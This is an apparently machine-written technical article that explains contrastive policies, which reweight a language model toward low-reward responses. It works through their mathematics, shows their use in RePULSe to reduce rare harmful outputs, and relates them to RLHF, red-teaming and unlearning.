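# Contrastive policies built from reward models: steering language models away from undesired outputs

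## Language models, reward models and rare bad outputs

A contrastive policy is a probability distribution over a language model's responses that favours the responses a reward model scores low. Developers normally train towards a distribution that favours high-scoring responses, and both distributions are built from a language model and a reward model. Researchers build a contrastive policy to steer a model away from it, either during training or while the model generates text. They have not settled on a name, and they also use "low-reward target distribution", "anti-expert" and "negative model" for closely related objects.

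### Probabilities over whole responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

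$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the response has probability 0.02. Drawing tokens one at a time from these distributions produces whole responses at the frequencies the formula gives. (Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives the same response every time and hides the rest of the distribution.)

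Any particular response of a hundred tokens has a tiny probability, whether it is good or bad, so what matters for safety is the total probability of all the responses to $x$ that people would call bad. That total can get very small, but it does not reach zero, because the softmax, which turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, never returns an exact zero.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over actions, and here the action is a whole response. The base model, $\pi_0$, is the policy before any reward-based training, though it has usually already learned to follow instructions.

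### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. Developers usually learn it from human judgements of the form "this response is better than that one". Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. That model treats the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as a function of the difference between their scores:

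$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model.

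Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, so only differences in score matter here. Interpreting a score of −5 therefore requires looking at the outputs that receive it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, read samples by hand before defining "bad" as a score under −5 with one reward model and under −7 with another.

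### The training objective and its solution

Training then changes the language model so that its responses score well. Pursuing the score alone tends to exploit the reward model's errors and to produce degenerate or repetitive text, so the usual objective also charges the policy for moving away from the base model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

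The first term is the average score of the responses the policy produces. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy shifts its weight onto responses that are improbable under the base model. The tilt strength $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between the terms: a large $\beta$ makes departures cheap and lets reward dominate. (Lambert writes $\beta$ for the penalty coefficient itself, so a large $\beta$ in his formulas is a small one here.)

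The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula. Multiply $J$ by $\beta$, write $\beta r$ as $\log \exp(\beta r)$, and everything collects into one expectation:

$$\beta J(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(\beta r(x,y))}\right]$$

The denominator looks like a distribution except that it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z^+(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(\beta r(x,y))$, fixes that and defines the reward-seeking policy:

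$$\pi^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(\beta r(x,y))}{Z^+(x)}$$

The objective is now $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^+) + \log Z^+(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^+$. So the best policy is $\pi^+$.

In the formula, $\pi_0$ carries over what the base model already treats as plausible text, $\exp(\beta r)$ multiplies each response up or down according to its score, and the normalising constant $Z^+$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. An invented prompt with three possible responses shows the effect at $\beta = 1$:

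| Response | Base probability | Reward | Multiplier exp(βr) | Product | Probability under π⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.70 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.903 | 0.867 |
| Vague | 0.29 | 0 | 1 | 0.290 | 0.132 |
| Insulting | 0.01 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.0014 | 0.0006 |

The probability of the insulting response drops from one in 100 to about one in 1,600. No finite $\beta$ would reduce it to zero, because the multiplier is always positive.

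How much bad output remains depends heavily on $\beta$. Reweighting changes the odds between two responses by a factor of $\exp(\beta \times \text{gap in reward})$. Zhao and colleagues set the penalty coefficient $1/\beta$ to 0.2 and 2 in their two larger experiments. With a gap of ten points, the first setting cuts the odds of the bad response by a factor of $e^{50}$, which in practice eliminates it. The second cuts them by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 150. At that setting, even the optimal policy $\pi^+$ produces a noticeable amount of bad output, and any policy that produces less scores lower on the objective.

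Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common as reinforcement learning has moved towards reasoning tasks with checkable answers, where many implementations switch it off. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would give low-scoring responses no probability, so they remain possible only because training has not reached the optimum.

### How REINFORCE gets there

Nobody can compute $\pi^+$ directly for a real model, since $Z^+$ is a sum over every possible response. Training takes small steps on the model's parameters, $\theta$, instead. One of the simplest and most widely used algorithms is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Its gradient, the direction of each step, is

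$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that makes response $y$ more probable, and the number in front sets its sign and size. The baseline $b$ is a typical score, so responses that score above it become more probable and those that score below it become less probable. Subtracting a baseline makes the step less noisy without changing its average direction. A common choice is to draw several responses to the same prompt and use the average score of the others as the baseline for each one. Subtracting $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ from the reward adds the KL penalty.

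The expectation is over responses $y \sim \pi_\theta$ sampled from the current model. In practice, the algorithm estimates it by sampling a batch of responses and averaging their scores. More elaborate methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), also learn from the current model's own samples.

### Why direct correction fades

Zhao and colleagues build their motivating argument on that dependence on the model's own samples. Laid out in steps, it runs:

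1. A response enters an update only if the model produces it during training, so training pushes a bad response down directly only when it samples that response.
2. Training that works makes bad responses rarer.
3. Bad responses therefore enter fewer and fewer updates, and direct correction fades.
4. Some probability remains on them when this happens.

The first step follows from the gradient. In the second-largest experiment, for example, each standard REINFORCE run makes four passes through 20,000 prompts, drawing five responses to each prompt per pass, for a total of 400,000 responses. A failure with probability one in a million would appear 0.4 times per run on average, and most runs would never produce it.

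Luckier samples would not help much, because the average gradient has the same weakness. It weights each response by its current probability. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and let $p$ be the probability of the bad one. Suppose also that the model holds one adjustable score per response and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An average REINFORCE step of size $\eta$ then lowers the log-odds of the bad response by $2\eta p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.1$ that is $0.18\eta$; at $p = 10^{-6}$ it is about $0.000002\eta$. Once $p$ is small, each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps as the one before. A real model shares its parameters across responses and uses an optimiser that rescales the steps, so these figures will not carry over exactly, but progress should still slow as $p$ shrinks.

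Training can still indirectly lower the probability of a response that the model never samples, in two ways. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of other responses lowers this one's. The model also uses the same parameters for all responses, so making a sampled bad response less likely can do the same to similar unsampled ones.

The first route weakens along with direct correction. In the two-response example, with the baseline at the average reward of $1 - p$, a good response beats the baseline by only $p$, so training barely raises its probability. The second route, generalisation, is harder to judge. It plausibly works well when rare failures resemble common ones, as insults tend to, and badly when a rare failure looks like nothing in the training samples. The strength of the whole argument probably depends on how well generalisation works, which can't be determined from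 the gradient formula alone.

Zhao and colleagues tested this directly on a small scale. They trained DistilGPT2, a small older language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", allowed at most two tokens of output, and used a toxicity classifier as the reward model. With outputs that short, they could calculate the exact total probability of any output containing a word from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words. Both REINFORCE and PPO cut that total quickly at the start of training and then reduced it little further. The main version of the test had no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the plateau. They chose this very small setting to illustrate the point, and it does not show how early the plateau would arrive in a large model.

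### What one in a million means in deployment

The fourth step, that some probability remains, has broader support. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They used no jailbreaks (wording designed to defeat safety training). For each request, they took one greedy response and then 10,000 random samples. They counted the requests that received at least one response that an automated judge labelled harmful.

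| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the second column may be judge error. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would on its own mark about 63% of requests as having produced something harmful. The real error rate was probably lower, at least on Olmo-3-7B's responses, because a uniform rate above roughly two in 100,000 would have produced more than that model's 17.9%. The requests also ask for harm, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users would meet a bad response. They show that safety-trained models still produce rare bad outputs, but not that fading correction is the cause.

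The probability of a rare bad output also depends on the prompt's wording, so a failure that looks negligible under one phrasing may not be under another. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful response at $5 \times 10^{-12}$. They had another model reword the request 25 times without adversarial intent, and the estimate for the worst rewording was $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. Both numbers are statistical estimates, since nobody could count events as rare as the first.

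Popular models answer billions of queries a day. At one billion queries and one failure in a million,

$$10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000 \text{ bad responses per day.}$$

A failure this rare would most likely never have appeared in the 400,000-response training run described above. Penalising low scores more harshly does not add unsampled responses to the batch, and according to Zhao and colleagues such changes usually lower average performance. Their training method, RePULSe, uses the same reward model to find bad responses deliberately, by drawing extra samples from a version of the current model reweighted towards low reward.

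## Defining a policy that favours low-reward outputs

Reweighting a model towards low reward takes one change of sign in the formula for $\pi^+$. The contrastive policy is

$$\pi^-(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(-\beta r(x,y))}{Z^-(x)}, \qquad Z^-(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(-\beta r(x,y))$$

The multiplier $\exp(-\beta r)$ now grows as the score falls, so each point by which one response scores below another multiplies its odds over the other by $e^\beta$.

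An invented prompt with four possible responses shows both policies side by side, with $\beta = 1$ for each:

| Response | π₀ | Reward | π₀ exp(r) | π⁺ | π₀ exp(−r) | π⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.600 | 2 | 4.4334 | 0.9340 | 0.0812 | 0.0536 |
| Vague | 0.300 | 0 | 0.3000 | 0.0632 | 0.3000 | 0.1979 |
| Rude | 0.099 | −2 | 0.0134 | 0.0028 | 0.7315 | 0.4825 |
| Abusive | 0.001 | −6 | 0.0000025 | 0.00000052 | 0.4034 | 0.2661 |
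| Sum | 1 | | 4.7468 | 1 | 1.5161 | 1 |

The abusive response has probability 1 in 1,000 under the base model, about 1 in 1.9 million under $\pi^+$ and about 1 in 4 under $\pi^-$.

Even so, the rude response is still the most common one under $\pi^-$. The base model produces it 99 times as often as the abusive one, and the four-point gap in reward raises the relative probability of the abusive response by a factor of only $e^4 \approx 55$. Which of the two is more likely depends on the tilt strength $\beta$. The abusive response gets 2.5% of the probability at $\beta = 0.5$, overtakes the rude one at about $\beta = 1.15$, and gets 97% at $\beta = 2$. In general, $\pi^-$ approaches the base model as $\beta$ approaches zero and concentrates on the lowest-scoring responses as $\beta$ grows.

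### The objective that π⁻ minimises

Like $\pi^+$, the contrastive policy is the exact solution of an optimisation problem. Here the aim is a low average reward, with the usual charge for moving away from the base model:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The steps that led to $\pi^+$ apply again, with the sign of the reward reversed:

$$\beta L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(-\beta r(x,y))}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^-) - \log Z^-(x)$$

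The minimum is therefore at $\pi = \pi^-$.

In the example, the base model has an average reward of 0.996 and no divergence from itself, so $L = 0.996$. A policy that always gave the abusive response would have the lowest possible average reward, −6, but its KL divergence would be $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$, so $L$ would be 0.91, hardly better than the base model. The contrastive policy has an average reward of −2.45 and a divergence of 2.04, so $L = -0.42$.

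This objective reverses the sign of the reward but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning on $-r$, with the KL penalty in place, therefore trains a model towards $\pi^-$. Minimising the ordinary training objective $J$ is a different problem, because it reverses both terms and so favours policies that depart from the base model.

OpenAI researchers once did roughly this by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was optimized for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. (Presumably the code counted the penalty as part of the reward, so the penalty was reversed twice and the score only once.) OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences*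 (2019) adds that human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished. This is a single case involving a small model, but it illustrates that low-reward training with a working KL penalty can produce fluent text of the kind people object to.

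### Why the base model stays in the formula

There are two obvious ways to take $\pi_0$ out, and both give a useless distribution.

The first option is to drop the KL penalty and minimise the average reward. The solution then puts all its probability on the lowest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the equivalent problem in training that maximises reward, and calls it distribution collapse. The paper stresses that neither a perfect reward function nor perfect exploration would prevent it, since the objective penalises any probability on responses that score below the best one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to the objective, which makes no reference to the base model without the penalty. A collapsed contrastive policy would always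 give the same terrible response, and a model that learned to avoid that response would have learned little about the others.

The second way is to keep the exponential and sample in proportion to $\exp(-\beta r)$ alone. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Zhao and colleagues observed that nonsense typically gets a low score, though not one of the very lowest. There are so many of these strings that a low score would be enough for them to make up nearly all the samples. This problem doesn't appear in the four-response example because every response in it is readable. Removing the base model there only raises the probability of the abusive response from 27% to 98%.

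The base model keeps the samples fluent. It also keeps them relevant, because $\pi^-$ preserves the ratio between the base probabilities of any two responses with the same score. If the base model produces one insult 100 times as often as another equally bad one, the first insult also appears 100 times as often among the samples. Training on those samples therefore concentrates on the failure that users are more likely to meet. Zhao and colleagues give this as their reason for including the model's own probabilities.

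Korbak and colleagues interpret $\pi^+$ as a Bayesian update, and the same interpretation applies to $\pi^-$. The base model is the prior, $\exp(-\beta r)$ serves as the evidence, and $\pi^-$ is the posterior. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the evidence for $\pi^+$ as the assumption that the language model is optimal. For $\pi^-$, the corresponding assumption is that the response has failed.

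Suppose a filter keeps every abusive response from the base model, and keeps any other response with a probability that shrinks by a factor of $e$ for each point of reward above that of the abusive ones. It then keeps 1.8% of the rude responses, 0.25% of the vague ones and 0.03% of the helpful ones. Out of a million responses, it keeps about 1,000 abusive, 1,813 rude, 744 vague and 201 helpful ones. The abusive responses are 1,000 of the 3,758 kept, or 27%, as in the table.

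Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian reading to separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Either step can fail on its own. If the reward model is wrong, the formula for $\pi^-$ may pick out responses that nobody minds, and improving the sampler will not fix this. Even if the formula is right, a sampler may miss most of the responses that the formula picks out.

### A threshold instead of a tilt

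A simpler definition draws a line at some reward $\eta$ and keeps only what falls below it:

$$\pi^-_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x,y) < \eta]}{\Pr_{\pi_0}[r(x,y) < \eta]}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so this policy is the base model conditioned on a score below $\eta$. It is the closest policy to the base model in KL divergence among all those that never produce a response scoring at or above $\eta$.

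Korbak and colleagues describe the reward-seeking counterpart, a dialogue system that must never swear but is otherwise free to behave normally. They multiply the base model by a binary function $b$, which should be 0 for any text with a curse in it. (Their printed definition has the two values the wrong way round, and taken literally it describes a system that always swears, which is the contrastive version.)

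In the four-response example, a threshold of $\eta = -5$ leaves only the abusive response, with probability 1. Raising the threshold to $\eta = -1$ also admits the rude response. The rude response is 99 times as likely as the abusive one under the base model, so their probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, compared with 0.48 and 0.27 under the tilted policy. A threshold ignores how far below it a response falls, so when common mild failures and rare severe ones both fall below it, nearly all the samples are mild.

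The two definitions also differ in what they count as "low". The tilt depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, since a constant added to all their scores cancels. It is therefore defined for every prompt, including those with no bad responses. If every response to a question about the weather scores between 4 and 5, the tilted $\pi^-$ favours those near 4. A threshold at −5 would exclude them all, leaving $\pi^-$ undefined because its denominator would be zero. Excluding them all seems better when the aim is to find bad outputs, provided that scores are comparable across prompts. Standard reward model training doesn't guarantee this, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

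The tilt also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, whereas the threshold policy stays the same if $\eta$ doubles too. Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with $\beta$ between 5 and 30, and used smaller values with the reward model whose scores spread more widely. Even at $\beta = 5$, one point of reward outweighs a 148-fold difference in probability, and the abusive response in the example would have more than 99.9999% of the probability under $\pi^-$. At these settings, the base model still makes gibberish unlikely, but it has much less influence on which of the fluent bad responses appear.

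The threshold version is closely related to conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure used in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning that averages reward over the worst few per cent of outcomes. If $\eta$ is set at a fixed percentile of the reward distribution, the average reward under $\pi^-_\eta$ is the CVaR. In the example, the rude and abusive responses together make up exactly the worst 10%, and their average reward is −2.04. Only one response in a thousand is abusive, so the abusive responses barely affect this average.

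Zhao and colleagues tried both definitions and used the tilt in their main experiments. The threshold did worse in what they call limited testing. They suspect the cause lies in training the separate model that finds low-reward samples. The tilt always provides a signal about which of that model's samples are worse than the others, even when none is especially bad, while the threshold provides no signal until a sample falls below it. If they are right, the threshold did worse because it is a harder target to learn, and it might be adequate for someone who already has a good supply of low-reward samples.

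### Which model to tilt

So far the formula has tilted the base model, which stays fixed. RePULSe tilts the model in training instead:

$$\pi^-_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\exp(-\beta_- r(x,y))$$

The sign $\propto$ means "equal up to the normalising constant". This target moves every time the parameters $\theta$ change.

The difference is easiest to see at the end of ordinary training. Suppose the model has reached the reward-seeking policy with strength $\beta_+$, so that $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\beta_+ r)$. Tilting it down with strength $\beta_-$ gives

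$$\pi_0\exp(\beta_+ r)\exp(-\beta_- r) = \pi_0\exp\big((\beta_+ - \beta_-)\,r\big)$$

before normalisation. When the two strengths are equal, the exponent vanishes and the result is the base model itself. The downward tilt has only undone the training. A weaker downward tilt leaves a policy that still seeks reward, and a stronger one gives a contrastive policy with net strength $\beta_- - \beta_+$. In the example, with $\beta_+ = 1$:

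| β₋ | Resulting policy, before normalisation | Probability of the abusive response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | π₀ exp(r) | about 1 in 1.9 million |
| 0.5 | π₀ exp(0.5r) | about 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 | π₀ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | π₀ exp(−r) | about 1 in 4 |

A downward tilt therefore favours bad outputs more than the base model does only if it is stronger than the training that preceded it. The penalty coefficient of 0.2 in one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments corresponds to $\beta_+ = 5$. At $\beta_- = 5$, the bottom of their preferred range, the low-reward target for a model trained to the optimum in the ordinary way would be the base model. Their method also pushes the trained model away from low-reward samples, so the model does not settle at $\pi^+$ and the identity won't hold exactly. It is still a useful check on whether a chosen $\beta_-$ is large enough.

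The same algebra shows that, at the optimum, tilting either model can give the same distribution, with strength $\beta_- - \beta_+$ if one tilts the fixed base. The choice of model matters in practice because real training does not reach the optimum, and it falls short by different amounts for different failures.

Suppose the base model produces two kinds of abuse, each with reward −6 and probability 1 in 1,000. Training has cut the probability of the first to 1 in a million but, because of poor generalisation, has left the second unchanged. A tilt of the base model would sample both equally often, so half of these samples would show a failure that is nearly gone. A tilt of the current model would sample the second kind 1,000 times as often as the first. Zhao and colleagues give essentially this reason for letting the target follow the model, which keeps training focused on low-reward outputs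 that are still relatively probable.

They also report that targets based only on the original model performed worse. The evidence is thin, just a footnote about limited testing with no figures, but it is consistent with the argument. A fixed target does have a practical advantage, because a sampler could learn it once and the samples would stay valid for the whole run, whereas a sampler for a moving target has to keep adapting as the target changes.

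The threshold variant is less attractive when the target follows the current model, because nothing below the threshold offsets the trained model's preference for higher reward. With $\eta = -1$, the rude response outnumbers the abusive one by 99 to 1 when the threshold applies to the base model, and by about 5,400 to 1 when it applies to $\pi^+$. This may be part of why the threshold did worse in RePULSe, where the target is always a version of the current model.

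### Related objects and similar names

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) posits a "negative model" that generates the responses people reject and a positive model that generates those they prefer. It treats both as energy-based models, in which each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a score, and describes the negative model as a degraded variant of the base model. The contrastive policy fits that description. However, the paper assumes the negative model as part of a mathematical argument about what preference training optimises, and does not build one from a reward model and sample from it.

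They also point out that reweighting cannot give any probability to a response that has none under the base model. A softmax never assigns exactly zero probability, so $\pi^-$ can favour any response if its reward is low enough, but the less likely the response is under the base model, the lower that reward must be. At $\beta = 1$, a response with base probability $10^{-30}$ would have to score about 69 points below a near-certain one to become equally likely under $\pi^-$.

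Some methods improve generated text by subtracting the token scores of a weaker "amateur" model, often a smaller one, from those of a stronger model. The amateur's typical faults, such as repetition and vagueness, come from lack of ability. It is not defined using a reward model, and it may be no more likely than the stronger model to produce fluent abuse. A negative model trained on reversed human preferences is much closer to $\pi^-$.

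Red-teamers search for prompts that lead a model to produce bad outputs, either by hand or with another language model or an optimisation algorithm. The contrastive policy $\pi^-$ instead takes the prompt as given and reweights the responses to it. Zhao and colleagues note that the two methods can be combined, with red-teaming supplying difficult prompts and $\pi^-$ producing more bad responses to each than ordinary sampling would.

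Unlearning methods, which aim to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model, usually start from a "forget set" of bad examples compiled beforehand. This set can include failures that the reward model would miss, but it can't adapt as the model changes, and it leaves out whatever its compilers did not think of. The contrastive policy finds its examples through the reward model, so it can include failures nobody listed but will miss those that the reward model scores well.

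Three published methods have names that suggest a contrastive policy, although none of them defines one:

- *Contrastive rewards.* Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample several baseline responses to each prompt before training and subtract their average score from the reward. The subtracted number is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the optimal policy is still $\pi^+$. Any improvement has to come from the way training proceeds.
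- *Contrastive policy gradient.* Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, compare the rewards of two independently generated responses and use the difference to weight the update for each. They prove that the unique optimum of their objective is again $\pi^+$. The attraction of the method is that it can learn from responses that the current model did not generate.
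- *Contrastive policy optimisation.* Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, compare the probability a model gives each token when the correct answer is in its prompt with the probability it gives the same token without that help. They use the gap to decide which tokens of a mathematical solution deserve credit or blame. Their second distribution is thus a better-informed version of the model, which makes it nearly the opposite of $\pi^-$.

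## The normalising constant

The constant $Z^-(x)$ weights each response's multiplier $\exp(-\beta r)$ by its base probability, so it is the average multiplier over the base model's responses:

$$Z^-(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\exp(-\beta r(x,y))\big]$$

In the four-response example at $\beta = 1$, $Z^-$ is about 1.52 and $Z^+$ about 4.75. $Z$ is also called the partition function. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) calls a distribution of this form, a base distribution times an exponential, a residual energy-based model.

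### Why nobody can add it up

The base model needs no such constant because a softmax makes the next-token probabilities sum to one at every step. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that this makes the probabilities of whole responses sum to one as well. Multiplying by $\exp(-\beta r)$ breaks this because the reward model scores finished responses, so the probabilities must be normalised by a sum over all finished responses.

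A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible two-token responses. A reward model that scored a million responses a second would take about 42 minutes to score them all, about four years for the three-token responses and about 200,000 years for the four-token ones. Zhao and colleagues needed only about 50,000 runs of DistilGPT2 for their exact calculation because they could check their word list token by token, whereas a reward model that reads the whole response would have to score each response separately.

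$Z$ is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this for $Z^+$ when rewards are 0 or 1, by drawing several responses from the base model and averaging their multipliers. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the multipliers vary.

### Shifting and stretching the rewards

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves the policy unchanged but multiplies $Z^-$ by $e^{-\beta c}$. In the example, adding 6 to every reward cuts $Z^-$ from 1.52 to 0.0038. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so we can't judge how bad a model's responses are from the size of $Z^-$ alone.

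Widening the gap between the rewards changes the policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give an example with two responses to a political question. The base model gives a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user assigns them rewards of 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the reward-seeking policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 1 would also give 23%, since the gap is still one point, but rewards of 0 and 3 would give 69%.

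### How Z⁻ changes with the tilt strength

Since rescaling the rewards amounts to changing $\beta$, the derivatives of $\log Z^-$ with respect to $\beta$ cover both. Differentiating the sum term by term brings down a factor of $-r$:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log Z^- = \frac{-\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\exp(-\beta r(x,y))}{Z^-} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^-}[r]$$

The slope of $\log Z^-$ is thus minus the average reward under the contrastive policy. (*BASIS* (2026) writes the average reward under $\pi^+$ as the same kind of ratio.) Differentiating once more with the quotient rule gives

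$$\frac{d^2}{d\beta^2}\log Z^- = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^-}[r^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^-}[r]\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^-}[r]$$

A variance is never negative, so a stronger tilt never raises the average reward under $\pi^-$. In the four-response example:

| β | Z⁻ | Average reward under π⁻ | Variance of reward under π⁻ | Abusive response's share of Z⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 0.1% |
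| 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.27 | 3.24 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1.52 | −2.45 | 5.70 | 27% |
| 2 | 168 | −5.86 | 0.56 | 97% |

$Z^-$ first falls, because the average reward starts out positive, and then rises steeply. The variance shows how sensitive the policy is to the choice of $\beta$. Near $\beta = 1$ an increase of 0.1 lowers the average reward by about 0.6, while near $\beta = 2$ it lowers it by about 0.06, since the abusive response already has nearly all the probability. (The last column is also the probability of the abusive response under $\pi^-$, because a response's probability is its share of the sum.)

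$\log Z^-$ also gives the lowest possible value of the objective $L$ that $\pi^-$ minimises, which is $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z^-$.

The same algebra works for features other than reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the change in any feature $g$ of the response between the base model and the reward-seeking policy. With the sign of the reward reversed, the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^-}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g, \exp(-\beta r)\big)}{Z^-}$$

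The contrastive policy therefore overproduces any feature that tends to occur in base-model responses with large multipliers. If the low-scoring responses happen to be short, its samples will be short too, whether or not shortness is undesirable.

### The product of the two constants

When both policies use the same $\beta$, $Z^+ Z^- \geq 1$. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of the reciprocals of some positive numbers is at least the reciprocal of their average:

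$$Z^- = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{1}{\exp(\beta r)}\right] \geq \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(\beta r)]} = \frac{1}{Z^+}$$

The two sides are equal only if every response the base model can produce has the same reward. In the example, the product is about 7.2. Adding the same number to every reward multiplies $Z^+$ and divides $Z^-$ by the same factor, so the product, unlike $Z^+$ or $Z^-$ alone, does not depend on the reward model's zero point.

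The product also measures how far apart the two policies are. Multiplying their formulas gives $\pi^+\pi^- = \pi_0^2/(Z^+Z^-)$ for each response, and taking square roots and summing gives

$$\sum_y \sqrt{\pi^+(y \mid x)\,\pi^-(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{Z^+Z^-}}$$

The left side is a standard measure of overlap, equal to 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no response in common. Here it is about 0.37.

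### Infinite sums and sums that depend on one response

If responses have a maximum length and every score is finite, $Z^-$ is finite because it is a sum of finitely many finite terms. It can be infinite only in an idealised model where scores have no lower limit. If the probability of a score below $-s$ shrinks like $e^{-as}$ as $s$ grows, $Z^-$ is finite for $\beta < a$ and infinite for $\beta \geq a$, where the formula no longer defines a policy. If the probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential (a heavy tail), $Z^-$ is infinite for every positive $\beta$.

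*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found results consistent with light ones. The paper acknowledges that a finite set of responses can't strictly have a heavy tail, and counts a tail as heavy if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over a wide enough range. However, it was concerned with very high rewards, whereas $Z^-$ depends on very low ones. When one of the reward models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores were roughly normal but skewed to the left, with a longer tail on the low side. This skew is not evidence that $Z^-$ is infinite, but the results for high rewards don't rule that out.

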